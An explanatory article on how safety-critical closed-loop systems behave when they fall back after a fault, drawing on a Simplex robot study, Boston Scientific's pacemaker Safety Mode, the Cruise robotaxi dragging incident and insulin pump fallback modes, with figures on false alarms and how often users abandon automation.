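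Even for a simple machine, a safety proof can fail when the machine behaves differently from the model. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering commands and measured how far the robot strayed before the backup recovered it. In an idealised simulation that used the same equations as their safety calculations, predicting one control step ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs.

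On the real robot, predicting one step ahead led to deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres. Predicting ten steps ahead still allowed three violations when the system could choose between two backups. Only predicting 15 steps ahead kept the robot within the limit in every configuration, with all deviations below 0.7 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to physical effects missing from their equations and conclude that real use needs extra safety margins.

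The researchers then used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver as the main controller, with a 12-step look-ahead. In three runs on an urban track, the robot strayed by at most 0.41 metres, and the backup intervened about once per run, for roughly a second. This is encouraging evidence that Simplex can supervise a learned controller. Engineers could find the right margin for the robot by making it fail repeatedly, but they can't do that with patients. They have to rely on simulations, animal tests and past records instead, so the margin for a patient is less certain and should be more cautious.

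### The arithmetic of false triggers

A more cautious trigger can cause many false alarms, because most checks take place when nothing is wrong. Suppose a monitor checks a patient every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and 0.5% of checks on a healthy system give a false positive. That produces 288 × 0.005 = 1.44 false triggers a day, or about 43 in a 30-day month. If there is one real fault a month and the monitor detects it 95% of the time, only about 2% of all triggers are real.

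Checking more often produces more false triggers. At the same error rate per check, a monitor that checks once a minute would produce 7.2 a day. The shorter interval that helped with the blood-pressure calculation therefore needs a much more accurate test.

One remedy is to require two positive checks in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that two particular checks are both false positives is 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000, and the chance that both detect a real fault is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

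| Rule | False triggers per month | Real triggers per month | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive check | 43 | 0.95 | 2% |
| Two in a row, independent errors | 0.22 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Two in a row, one false positive in ten repeats | 4.3 | 0.90 | 17% |

The drawback is a delay of one interval, here five minutes. If a patient's pressure is falling by 3 mmHg per minute, it will drop another 15 mmHg in that time. Smoothing a noisy signal involves a similar trade-off. When Jäger and colleagues estimated how sharply the robot's path curved, a long averaging window filtered out noise but could miss a sudden bend, while a short one followed the bend but triggered needless interventions.

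The table's last row shows how much the improvement depends on errors being independent from one check to the next. If one false positive in ten is followed by another, the share of triggers that are real falls from 81% to 17%. Checking the same signal again often repeats an error because its cause is still there five minutes later. For example, a patient may be lying on the tubing, or a pressure sensor may be mounted at the wrong height. Missed faults can repeat too, so a monitor that misses a slow drift once may keep missing it.

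Checking a different source of evidence can help more than rechecking the same one. After one suspicious reading from the arterial catheter, the system could immediately inflate a cuff on the other arm instead of waiting five minutes. The cuff can also be wrong, but a blocked catheter won't affect its reading. Both methods can be inaccurate in a patient with very poor circulation, so designers should measure how often they are wrong together rather than multiply their error rates.

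The acceptable number of false triggers depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a lift door with Auto GCAS. An unnecessary stop by the door is a minor nuisance, but failing to detect a person is dangerous. With Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers of Auto GCAS asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to, then set the system to act later than an alert pilot would.

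Hospitals could ask nurses when they would step in, and set the trigger slightly later if the patient could still recover. This would reduce needless calls, which can lead to alarm fatigue, where staff respond more slowly or stop responding. A delay isn't suitable for every trigger. The system can briefly recheck a noisy signal in a stable patient, but it should call someone the first time a patient reports crushing chest pain.

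## Choosing what the system does until someone arrives

The system enters its fallback mode when the trigger fires, so its designers must decide in advance what happens to the treatment in that mode. They have five main options. Each relies on an assumption about the patient, and the fallback itself can do harm if that assumption is false.

| Fallback | What it assumes | When it suits | How it fails |
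|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last output | The last dose was right, and the patient's needs won't change much during the wait. | Short signal gaps in a steady patient | It freezes a dose that came from a bad reading, or a correction meant to last a minute. |
| Move to a preset level | One known level is acceptable for this patient. | Treatments with a wide margin between too little and too much | The level is wrong for a patient with unusual needs, and the jump to it is a disturbance. |
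| Reduce in steps | Less treatment is safer than more, and the patient can gradually do without it. | Sedatives and opioids, where an overdose can stop breathing | It withdraws treatment from a patient who still depends on it. |
| Switch to a simpler verified controller | The backup's inputs still work, and its simple rules suit this patient. | A crash in the main software while the sensor and pump still work | The rules are too crude for some patients. |
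| Stop treatment and only monitor | The patient is safe without treatment for the whole wait. | Treatments that do more harm uncontrolled than absent | The patient gets worse while the device records it. |

Holding the last output can be risky because a closed-loop controller adjusts its output all the time, and the last command may have been an unusual one. Suppose a norepinephrine pump has run at 6 ml per hour all afternoon. Two nurses turn the patient, the blood pressure dips, and the controller doubles the rate to 12. Two minutes later the sensor cable comes loose. If the system holds its last output, the patient gets twice the usual dose until someone arrives.

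Holding the average of the previous 20 minutes would give 6.6 ml per hour instead. But if the pressure fell because the patient was getting worse, 12 may have been the right rate, and 6.6 is too low. The software can't tell these situations apart without a pressure reading, but a nurse at the bedside often can.

In the FDA's lost-sensor example, the drug device notifies the user and moves to a preset level. It is then in an open-loop mode, in which readings from the patient no longer affect the dose. The FDA recommends that the device also show how much drug it delivered in automatic mode, the patient's vital-sign history, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem.

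The example leaves open who should set the level in advance. A manufacturer's setting has to suit every patient, which is unrealistic for norepinephrine because one patient may need several times as much as another. A clinician can enter a level for each patient, as with the background rate on an insulin pump, but then someone has to keep it up to date.

The effect of a stepwise reduction depends on how long the wait lasts. Cutting the dose by 10% every ten minutes leaves 73% of it after half an hour, but only 28% after two hours. If nobody comes, the reduction eventually amounts to stopping the dose. Designers can set a floor below which the dose won't fall, but then they have to justify that floor as they would a preset level.

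Unlike the fixed schedules, a simpler controller can keep responding to the patient. But it needs a working sensor, so if the arterial cable is loose, it would have to use another one, such as a blood-pressure cuff. Stopping makes more sense for a machine that cools feverish patients. If the temperature probe falls out and the machine stops, the patient will usually warm up gradually, but uncontrolled cooling could lower their temperature too far.

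A failed component can also rule out an option. The FDA warns that a failed actuator can stop a treatment or deliver it outside acceptable limits. If the pump has jammed, a command to hold the rate does nothing, and the patient needs a second pump or a person to step in.

### Limits on delivered treatment

Once a system stops responding to the patient, fixed limits become the main protection against a dangerous dose. The FDA suggests several kinds of limits for closed-loop devices in general, and notes that not all apply to every device.

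Upper and lower bounds limit the treatment at any moment. For a device that delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas, the FDA gives a lower bound of 21% oxygen, about the share in air. For a drug, the upper bound could be the maximum infusion rate on its label.

A limit on the total amount guards against a rate that is safe for minutes but not for hours. At 500 ml per hour, a fluid pump delivers 1.5 litres during a three-hour wait. A cap of 500 ml would take effect after one hour, or after 12 minutes if the patient had already received 400 ml in automatic mode. The total therefore has to include what was delivered before the system entered fallback.

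The FDA also counts treatment that the device has delivered but the body hasn't yet responded to. A sedative given a few minutes ago may not have reached its full effect, and a controller that leaves it out of the total could add another dose too soon. Designers also need to decide what the system should do when it reaches a cap, because if the pump simply stops, the cap has only delayed a hard stop.

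Limiting the rate of change helps prevent the treatment from swinging up and down, and can make the switch into fallback more gradual. At a limit of 1 ml per hour each minute, the norepinephrine pump would take six minutes to go from 12 to 6 ml per hour, which gives the nurse time to notice falling blood pressure. The same limit would slow an urgent increase, so designers may need different limits for increases and reductions.

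The FDA's list also includes allowable overshoot and undershoot, or how far a response may pass its target. If the target is a blood pressure, the system can't enforce this limit after losing the pressure signal. The pump can still limit the rate and total amount it delivers.

Limits like these exclude some dangerous doses but don't determine the right one. A mixture with 21% oxygen is within the FDA's bound, yet it could kill a patient who needs 60%.

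### Ventilation, oxygen and fluids

One patient may need a different fallback for each treatment. Suppose the patient with septic shock is on a ventilator, separate controllers adjust the breaths, oxygen and intravenous fluids, and each controller loses its sensor.

The ventilator must keep delivering breaths. A deeply sedated or paralysed patient can't take over breathing, so stopping could be fatal within minutes, and a gradual reduction would only delay the same outcome. A reasonable preset is a fixed rate and volume that a clinician chose for this patient, with the ventilator's own pressure limits still active.

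For oxygen, holding the last level is often reasonable, and the system might raise it slightly in case the patient's blood oxygen is falling undetected. In a premature baby, though, too much oxygen can damage the eyes, so an increase that would be sensible for an adult carries its own risk. The last reading may also be misleading, because pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can be less accurate when oxygen is low and accuracy matters most, as the FDA notes.

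Infused fluid accumulates in the patient, and staff can't easily remove it. If the patient is stable, the pump could drop to a trickle that keeps the line open, because half an hour with little fluid usually does less harm than an extra litre. During an operation with heavy bleeding, the same reduction could be disastrous. The FDA says that safe mitigations differ between patient populations, places of use and clinical workflows.

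One control loop's fallback can also affect another loop. If the fluid pump slows while the norepinephrine controller is still working, blood pressure may fall and the controller will give more of the drug to compensate, which can hide the problem from staff. The FDA recommends that manufacturers characterise how control loops interact, and this analysis should include what each loop does when another is in fallback.

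### Boston Scientific's Safety Mode

A pacemaker detects the heart's own beats and sends an electrical pulse when a beat doesn't come. Boston Scientific's pacemakers have a simple backup called Safety Mode, which runs on separate, minimal hardware. Boston Scientific (2026) describes it as protection against lasting or repeated faults in the processor, program code or memory. Three resets within about 48 hours trigger it, and the device can't return to normal operation afterwards.

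Boston Scientific (2024) traced the resets in some of its Accolade pacemakers to variations in battery assembly that could raise the battery's internal resistance. When the device used extra power, typically to transmit data by radio, the voltage dropped and the device reset. About 70% of Safety Mode events happened while clinic staff were reading data from the device, so a routine check often triggered the fallback. The rest happened outside the clinic, without staff supervising the patient.

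Safety Mode paces the heart's lower chambers at a fixed 72.5 pulses per minute. It can count signals as small as 0.25 millivolts as heartbeats, a tenth of the usual pacemaker setting of 2.5 millivolts. It measures these signals between the tip of the lead and the pacemaker's case. Boston Scientific explains that measuring between two points on the lead would not work for every patient because some leads don't allow it.

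The false assumption was that one group of settings could support any patient until surgeons replaced the device. Because the measuring path is wide and the sensitivity high, the pacemaker can register electrical activity from other muscles as heartbeats and withhold its pulses. This may not harm a patient whose heart still beats adequately, but one who depends on the pacemaker may faint or die. The company said in 2023 that pauses could last about 20 seconds, according to a conference abstract by Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025), *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*.

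Other features of Safety Mode made the situation worse. According to FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*, Safety Mode uses more power, which increases the load on the part that has failed. Clinicians can often hold a magnet over a pacemaker to make it pace steadily regardless of what it senses, but Safety Mode disables that response. Even replacing the device is hazardous, because electrical surgical tools can suppress the pacing, and pacing stops when the surgeon lifts the device out of its pocket under the skin.

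Only an office visit or remote monitoring can reveal that a pacemaker is in Safety Mode, according to FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024). A patient without remote monitoring could therefore spend months between check-ups in a mode the maker intended only as a short-term backup.

By March 18, 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. Those figures cover the whole battery problem, which most often leads to early replacement of the device, so they don't measure how often pacing paused. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) lists 1,360 Safety Mode events from this cause among about 1.84 million devices distributed, or roughly one in 1,350.

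Pacemakers therefore rarely entered Safety Mode, but when they did, the consequences for vulnerable patients were often serious. The notice cites a study by Caughron and colleagues, who found major complications, such as fainting, injury from a fall or death, in 52% of the at-risk patients whose pacemakers had entered Safety Mode.

Other manufacturers' fallback modes suggest that the settings mattered. In a full paper also titled *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's adverse event reports from 2021 to 2024. Of 574 major events, 525 involved Safety Mode, 31 Abbott's equivalent and 18 Medtronic's. Nobody can turn these counts into rates without knowing how many devices entered each mode. But the reports described withheld pacing in 204 of the 349 fainting episodes in Safety Mode, and in none of those involving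 the Abbott and Medtronic modes.

Boston Scientific first advised doctors to replace the affected pacemakers early in at-risk patients, once the remaining battery life reached four years. In August 2025 it released software that tests the battery every day and raises an alert if resistance is high. If the problem worsens, the software switches off the wireless link before repeated resets can trigger Safety Mode.

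This remedy had two faults. The radio still woke up briefly to look for a monitoring session, which could trigger Safety Mode. A nearby magnet could also make the test report a battery problem that didn't exist, and that false report cut off remote monitoring. The company released another update in March 2026 to correct both faults, but a smaller risk remains during some clinic checks.

Switching off the wireless link is also a fallback, but it stops a pacemaker from reporting trouble from the patient's home. Since the March update, a remotely monitored patient whose link has switched off because of the battery appears on a "Patient Not Monitored" page after 14 days. Safety Mode has not changed in the same way. In April 2026, Boston Scientific still listed its fixed rate and high sensitivity. Doctors had received warnings about both in 2021, when an earlier family of pacemakers had the same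 problem, according to the Heart Rhythm Society.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

Safety Mode applied the same settings to everyone. A driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, instead selected its fallback based on what its software detected, and the software was wrong. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

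The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her, trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the collision triggered the software to choose between pulling out of traffic and staying still, based on factors such as the other people or vehicles involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. The software classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The car had little to gain from moving, because it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent found the software had also failed to recognise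 that the car was in that lane.

Engineers call the result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk is not guaranteed to be minimal. Pulling over after a minor collision can protect passengers and other drivers, but it is safe only if the space under and around the car is clear.

A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence for that assumption should be. Let p be the probability that someone is trapped, H the harm from moving in that case, and h the harm from blocking traffic if nobody is trapped. Leaving aside the smaller effects, the car should stay still when:

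p × H > (1 − p) × h

If, for illustration, dragging someone is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane, staying still is better once the probability that someone is under the car exceeds about 0.1%. The car had correctly classified the pedestrian as recently as 0.3 seconds before impact, so after the collision the chance that she was underneath was surely much higher than that.

Waiting briefly for help would also have done little harm. Remote staff had video and audio from the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed at least an override from remote staff before moving again.

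A different safety check limited the injury. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and one wheel began to spin, which triggered a degraded mode that slowed the car to a stop. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check detected that the car was not moving as expected, but it didn't identify a person underneath. A medical system could have a similar check on its fallback. For example, if cuff readings fall steadily after a pump switches to a fixed rate, the system should call staff again more urgently, even if it can't identify the cause.

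The pedestrian survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise, one reason the state gave was that the company had not told officials about the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days after the suspension, after estimating that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

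In November, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car still on October 2. The update corrects the classification error, but Koopman's proposal would also protect against undiscovered errors, because a person would look before the car moved.

### Analysing the fallback as a hazard

Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, according to Koopman, but the design couldn't handle the situation. An analysis limited to which parts might break would miss this kind of danger. Safety Mode also worked as its designers had specified, including when it turned on after three resets.

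The FDA recommends that manufacturers list hazardous situations, the risks that result from each and how they have addressed them. A fallback usually appears in such an analysis as a way of reducing some other risk. It should also have its own entry as a possible cause of harm, with the designers checking each assumption on which it relies. For a norepinephrine pump that switches to a fixed rate, part of the analysis might look like this:

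| Assumption | How it could be false | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The dose was right when the signal failed. | The sensor had been reading too low, so the controller had already raised the dose. | Return to the rate from before the readings changed. |
| The patient's needs stay the same. | The patient starts to bleed. | Measure pressure with a cuff and call again if it falls. |
| The drug still reaches the patient. | The movement that pulled out the cable also kinked the drug line. | Keep the pump's blockage alarm active in fallback. |
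| The syringe lasts until someone arrives. | Only 4 ml remain at 12 ml per hour, which is enough for 20 minutes. | Include the time remaining in the call to the nurse. |
| The nurse can take over at once. | The pump accepts commands only from the controller. | Let the nurse set the rate on the pump itself. |

The last row follows the FDA's recommendation that a fallback should not make it harder for the user to take over safely. Designers should also consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the necessary controls and what training they need.

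Some patients don't meet the assumptions behind a fallback even before anything fails. In December 2024, Boston Scientific asked doctors to identify the patients whom Safety Mode could harm, more than six years after it had built the affected pacemakers. A hospital can check whether the standard fallback would be dangerous for a patient before connecting them to a closed-loop pump. If it would be, the hospital can choose another fallback or use manual control from the start.

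## Insulin pumps that keep dosing when the glucose signal fails

Automated insulin delivery is a well-documented example of a treatment that continues in restricted form after a fault. People with diabetes use these systems at home, school and work, so the alarm usually alerts the patient, a parent or another carer. That person may be asleep, and may be a child.

In a closed-loop insulin system, a sensor measures glucose under the skin, a pump infuses rapid-acting insulin, and an algorithm adjusts the infusion, typically every five minutes. The steady background supply is called basal insulin, and a larger single dose, usually for a meal, is called a bolus. Many of these systems are "hybrid" closed loops, which adjust basal insulin automatically but rely on the user to order a bolus before eating.

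### Too little insulin and too much

A pump user with type 1 diabetes normally takes no long-acting insulin, so ketoacidosis can develop within hours if the pump stops. But a pump that keeps giving a large dose without a current glucose reading can cause severe hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), because insulin under the skin keeps lowering glucose for hours after delivery and can't be removed.

According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025), the manual for a tubeless pump that sticks to the skin, falsely high glucose readings can make the system deliver too much insulin, which can lead to seizure, unconsciousness or death. Falsely low readings can make it withhold insulin for so long that the patient develops ketoacidosis, which can also be fatal.

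A pump that has lost its glucose signal therefore needs to give a modest dose that will do little harm whether glucose is high or low until someone checks. Medtronic and Insulet differ on how to calculate that dose and how long the pump may keep giving it.

### Ninety minutes of Safe Basal

The fallback on Medtronic's MiniMed 770G pump delivers insulin at a constant rate and ignores the current sensor readings. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* explains that the pump works out this rate from the user's own delivery history, and that the user can't change it. The pump enters Safe Basal when:

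- it has received no sensor reading for more than five minutes
- the sensor may be reading lower than the true glucose
- the user enters a blood glucose result that differs from the sensor reading by 35% or more
- automated delivery has been at its maximum for four hours
- automated delivery has been at its minimum for two and a half hours
- the user changes the sensor.

Several of these triggers can fire while readings are still arriving. A 35% mismatch suggests the sensor is wrong. Four hours at maximum delivery may mean insulin is leaking instead of reaching the body.

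Safe Basal moves the dose back towards the user's average after a long spell at either the maximum or the minimum. In both cases, the user has to enter a blood glucose reading, normally from a fingerstick, before automatic adjustment resumes. Raising the dose from the minimum could be dangerous if the user's glucose really is low.

If nobody resolves the cause within 90 minutes, the pump enters Manual Mode. It keeps delivering insulin, but it stops using a rate based on recent deliveries and switches to basal rates that the user or a clinician programmed earlier. Those rates may be out of date, since they were perhaps set months ago.

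### Omnipod 5's Limited state

The Omnipod 5 waits longer, entering a state called "Automated: Limited" after 20 minutes without a reading. Every five minutes in this state, it compares the basal rate that the user has programmed for that time of day with an "adaptive rate" and delivers the lower one. The system calculates the adaptive rate from the user's recent total daily insulin and updates it each time the user changes the Pod, the disposable pump, which lasts up to three days.

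An example shows why the lower rate is safer. Suppose a child needs 0.8 units of insulin an hour overnight, one unit lowers glucose by 80 mg/dL, and the signal fails for six hours. At 0.6 units an hour, the child receives 1.2 units too little. If we ignore delays in insulin action, glucose rises by 96 mg/dL, from 130 to 226. That is too high, but one such night is unlikely to cause an emergency. At 1.0 unit an hour, the child receives 1.2 units too much, and glucose falls from 130 to 34 mg/dL, which could cause a seizure.

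The system makes an exception if it had already paused insulin, usually because glucose was low or falling. It continues the pause until an hour has passed without readings, then restarts insulin at the lower of the two rates, because the last reading is by then too old to justify withholding insulin.

Suppose the last reading arrives at 2 a.m. The two systems would respond as follows:

| Time | MiniMed 770G | Omnipod 5 |
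|---|---|---|
| Just after 2:05 | Safe Basal starts. | Normal automated mode continues. |
| 2:20 | Safe Basal continues. | Limited starts, but any earlier pause continues. |
| 2:30 | The pump alerts the user to the lost signal. | Limited continues. |
| 3:00 | Safe Basal continues. | An alarm sounds, and paused insulin restarts. |
| About 3:35 | The pump enters Manual Mode. | Limited continues. |
| 6:00 | Manual Mode continues. | Limited continues, with further alarms. |

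The Medtronic pump alerts the user half an hour earlier than the Omnipod. The Omnipod's longer delay avoids needless changes during short gaps, which can happen when the user's body blocks the signal between sensor and Pod. Its alarm repeats every 15 minutes until the user acknowledges it, and a new one follows every 60 minutes until readings return. The pump can stay in Limited indefinitely, so if a family sleeps through the alarms, the pump will still be delivering the lower rate in the morning.

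The algorithm runs on the Pod, so automated delivery continues even if the user leaves the phone or handheld controller in another room. The user may then miss the app's notifications, but the Pod also beeps.

### The 2026 update

Insulet's latest software changed a different part of the fallback. The Omnipod 5 raises an alarm when it has paused insulin, or delivered the maximum, for too long without the expected effect on glucose. Under *About Automated Mode*, a chapter from an earlier manual, users who received this alarm had to check their glucose with a meter, switch to Manual Mode and stay there for at least five minutes. Insulet explains in the newer manual that this step signalled to the system that the user was aware of the problem and considering what to do.

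People with older Pods still have to switch to Manual Mode, but those with newer Pods get a "Check blood glucose" alarm instead. When glucose has stayed high, the system can continue automated delivery while the user checks, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet launches enhanced Omnipod 5 algorithm with 100 mg/dL target*. When a long pause triggers the alarm, the system enters Limited until the user acknowledges it. Insulet announced the US rollout in June 2026, after FDA clearance in December 2025. The 20-minute and one-hour limits for a lost signal are the same in both manuals.

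The update lets the system alert the user without switching off automation, which makes sense when the readings are right and the patient needs more insulin. But if the sensor is reading falsely high, the system may keep giving too much insulin until someone checks with a meter. The old rule interrupted that delivery, but only after the user responded to the alarm. Close Concerns, which reports on the diabetes industry, asked how much the update would reduce exits from automated mode in everyday use. Insulet gave no figure in its announcement.

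### What ends automation

An exit from automated mode takes up the user's time and stops automatic adjustment until the system resumes it. Exits were frequent on the MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop system on the market. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months. The children averaged 5.8 exits a week. Most exits followed prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration (calibrating means entering a fingerstick result to correct the sensor).

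The children still spent a median of 81% of the time in automated mode, and none had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis during those three months. The share of readings in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 56% to 65%. The system therefore helped despite the interruptions, at least in families who had agreed to have an adult with the child every night.

A more detailed record of exits comes from a trial of two types of insulin. Ozer, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, had adults use each insulin for seven weeks and analysed data from 37 of them. The two periods together produced 1,194 exits:

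| Recorded cause | Exits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose above 300 mg/dL for one hour, or above 250 for three | 359 | 30% |
| Not identified | 317 | 27% |
| Maximum delivery for 4 hours, then 90 minutes of Safe Basal | 194 | 16% |
| User switched automation off | 171 | 14% |
| Minimum delivery for 2.5 hours, then 90 minutes of Safe Basal | 144 | 12% |
| User suspended the pump | 9 | 1% |

Prolonged high glucose and maximum delivery together account for 46% of the exits. In those cases the pump handed control back just when the patient's glucose was hard to manage. In 338 exits, more than a quarter of the total, the full 90 minutes of Safe Basal ran out before anyone fixed the cause. The list has no category for a lost signal, which may have caused some of the unidentified exits.

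Participants had 142 high-glucose exits with the faster insulin, which reduced the rise in glucose after a test meal, and 217 with the standard one. Ozer and colleagues didn't design the trial to test this difference, but the result suggests that better treatment can prevent some exits without changing the trigger. With either insulin, participants spent only 68% to 69% of the time in automated mode, although they had to be willing to aim for at least 80% to join the trial.

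### Why people stopped using it

Many users stopped using automation altogether. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) enrolled 84 patients who were starting the 670G. Five never returned, which left 79 people aged 9 to 61. Of the 68 people with data from the first week, 67 started Auto Mode. But at least 22 of the 79 (28%) had stopped using it by three months. That share was 34% at six months, 35% at nine and 33% at twelve, so most of those who quit did so early.

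Sixteen of the 26 people who had stopped using the system by the end of the year did so because of sensor problems. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared hypoglycaemia, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. Lal and colleagues also identify alarms and calibration as major concerns for patients. A sensor that often needs attention triggers more fallbacks and gives users a reason to abandon the system.

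Lal and colleagues found that, at every visit, people who used Auto Mode more had better HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. This may be partly because people who manage their diabetes carefully also keep automation running. But people who stopped using Auto Mode lost any benefit it had given them.

Two other studies, both reported by the medical news site Healio, found similar patterns. In the first (Healio, 2019), mostly of teenagers, 38% dropped out. The 19% who had completely stopped using automated mode mostly blamed the sensor or forced exits. In the second, *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (Healio, 2020), 30% of young users had stopped by six months. That group's average time in automated mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth.

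The losses aren't inevitable. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, 10 of 71 children stopped using their hybrid closed-loop systems, six of them in the first six months. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, new 670G users were given a structured start, and none dropped out during the three-month study. But about a fifth of eligible patients declined to take part, and those who agreed may have been more motivated. Three months is also too short to show whether they would keep using the system.

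Families can also keep using a system but stop responding to its alarms. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of research on children with type 1 diabetes, cites a survey in which about a quarter of parents and carers admitted not responding when glucose alarms went off repeatedly. The survey covered glucose monitors in general, but a pump in fallback also depends on parents and carers to respond.

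### Fewer exits on a later system

Medtronic redesigned its algorithm partly to reduce exits. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues tested the new version in 157 people aged 14 to 75 for about three months (*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, 2022). Participants averaged 1.2 exits a week and spent 94.9% of the time in closed loop. The new system also gives automatic correction boluses when glucose is high, which should prevent some of the long spells of high glucose that used to end automation.

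Of the remaining exits, 0.3 a week came from users switching automation off. Safe Basal timeouts caused another 0.3 a week because nobody had calibrated the sensor, and 0.2 because the sensor had expired. These two kinds of timeout made up about two-fifths of all exits, so neglected upkeep now caused more exits than any fault in the readings. About a quarter of all exits happened between midnight and 6 a.m., or roughly one every three weeks.

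The drop from 5.8 exits a week to 1.2 doesn't measure the effect of the new algorithm, because neither study had a control group and their participants differed. Forlenza and colleagues studied children, while three-quarters of the participants in the later study were adults. Age seems to matter, since the adolescents in the later study averaged 1.6 exits a week and the adults 1.1. Carlson and colleagues also required more than six months of pump experience, and they acknowledge that their participants' glucose was already fairly well controlled.

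A randomised trial called FLAIR gives a fairer comparison, because its 113 adolescents and young adults used both systems for 12 weeks each. Carlson and colleagues report that time in the target range was 57% at the start, 63% on the 670G and 67% on the newer system. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the newer system also produced fewer alerts and that time in hypoglycaemia was similar. The trial is good evidence that the redesign helped, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in exits came from the algorithm.

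Medtronic then paired the system, now called the 780G, with a sensor that needs no calibration. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G*, exits averaged 0.1 a day, or roughly 0.7 a week. Without the timeouts for missed calibration, the earlier rate of 1.2 a week would have been about 0.9, so the new sensor could plausibly explain much of the further drop. Removing the need to calibrate may have helped these users as much as a better fallback would have.

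### When the preset rate is wrong

After a longer failure, the patient's safety can depend on a basal rate that someone entered into the pump months earlier. Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* that a badly set rate can expose patients to persistently high or low glucose when a closed loop fails and returns to manual mode. Basal insulin makes up 30% to 50% of the daily total, so an error in the rate affects a large part of the treatment.

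They analysed about 45 days of records from each of 12 adults. Their algorithm first removes periods when a meal was probably affecting glucose, then measures how much glucose changed during each hour of the day. If the basal rate is right, glucose should stay level between meals. A rise suggests too little insulin, and a fall too much.

Of the 288 hourly values, one for each hour of the day in each participant, 286 differed from zero. Gasca Garcia and colleagues count all 286 as signs of an incorrect rate, which is too strict, because a change of a few mg/dL in an hour is harmless. The largest changes are more worrying. At the fastest fall, 25.5 mg/dL in an hour, a patient who started at 120 mg/dL would drop below 70 in about two hours. At the fastest rise, 46 mg/dL in an hour, the same patient would go above 250 in three hours.

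Gasca Garcia and colleagues inferred the danger from past records of people using older pumps, which don't continuously adjust basal insulin, so no one in the study was harmed by a failed closed loop. Their method of removing meals was correct in about 74% of its classifications, so some of the changes may reflect food instead of a wrong basal rate. The study gives good reason to check preset rates, but it can't show how often a wrong one injures someone in fallback.

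Automation can make errors in the programmed basal rates harder to notice. On the Omnipod 5, changing these rates has no effect on the algorithm in automated mode, except with a user's first Pod or a restart after a long break. A child's insulin needs may grow by half in a year while the algorithm adapts and the glucose readings look fine, so the outdated program matters only when the sensor fails.

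The designs protect against this to different degrees. Safe Basal avoids the programmed rate for 90 minutes, after which Manual Mode relies on it entirely. Limited protects against a programmed rate that is too high, because the adaptive rate will usually be lower. But if the programmed rate is too low, the patient gets too little insulin for as long as the signal is missing. If the user switches the Omnipod to Manual Mode, it delivers the programmed rate even if that rate is too high.

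Clinics could catch many of these errors by comparing the programmed rates with what the pump has recently delivered automatically. If the program gives 0.6 units an hour overnight but the algorithm has averaged 0.9 for the past month, someone should find out why. Copying the average into the program would be risky, because it may include extra insulin for late meals or an illness. Traditional testing avoids this by having patients fast for 6 to 12 hours at different times of day, but it is demanding and clinics seldom do it. Gasca Garcia and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis every 45 days instead. The analysis can flag hours when the rate looks wrong, but it doesn't yet recommend a new rate, so a clinician still has to choose one.

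## Calling staff and handing over control

An insulin pump sounds its alarm beside the person it treats, but in a hospital the person who has to decide may be with another patient two rooms away. The system has to reach them, explain the situation and try someone else if they don't answer. Whoever answers then has to take over a treatment they haven't been adjusting themselves.

### Whom to call and by what channel

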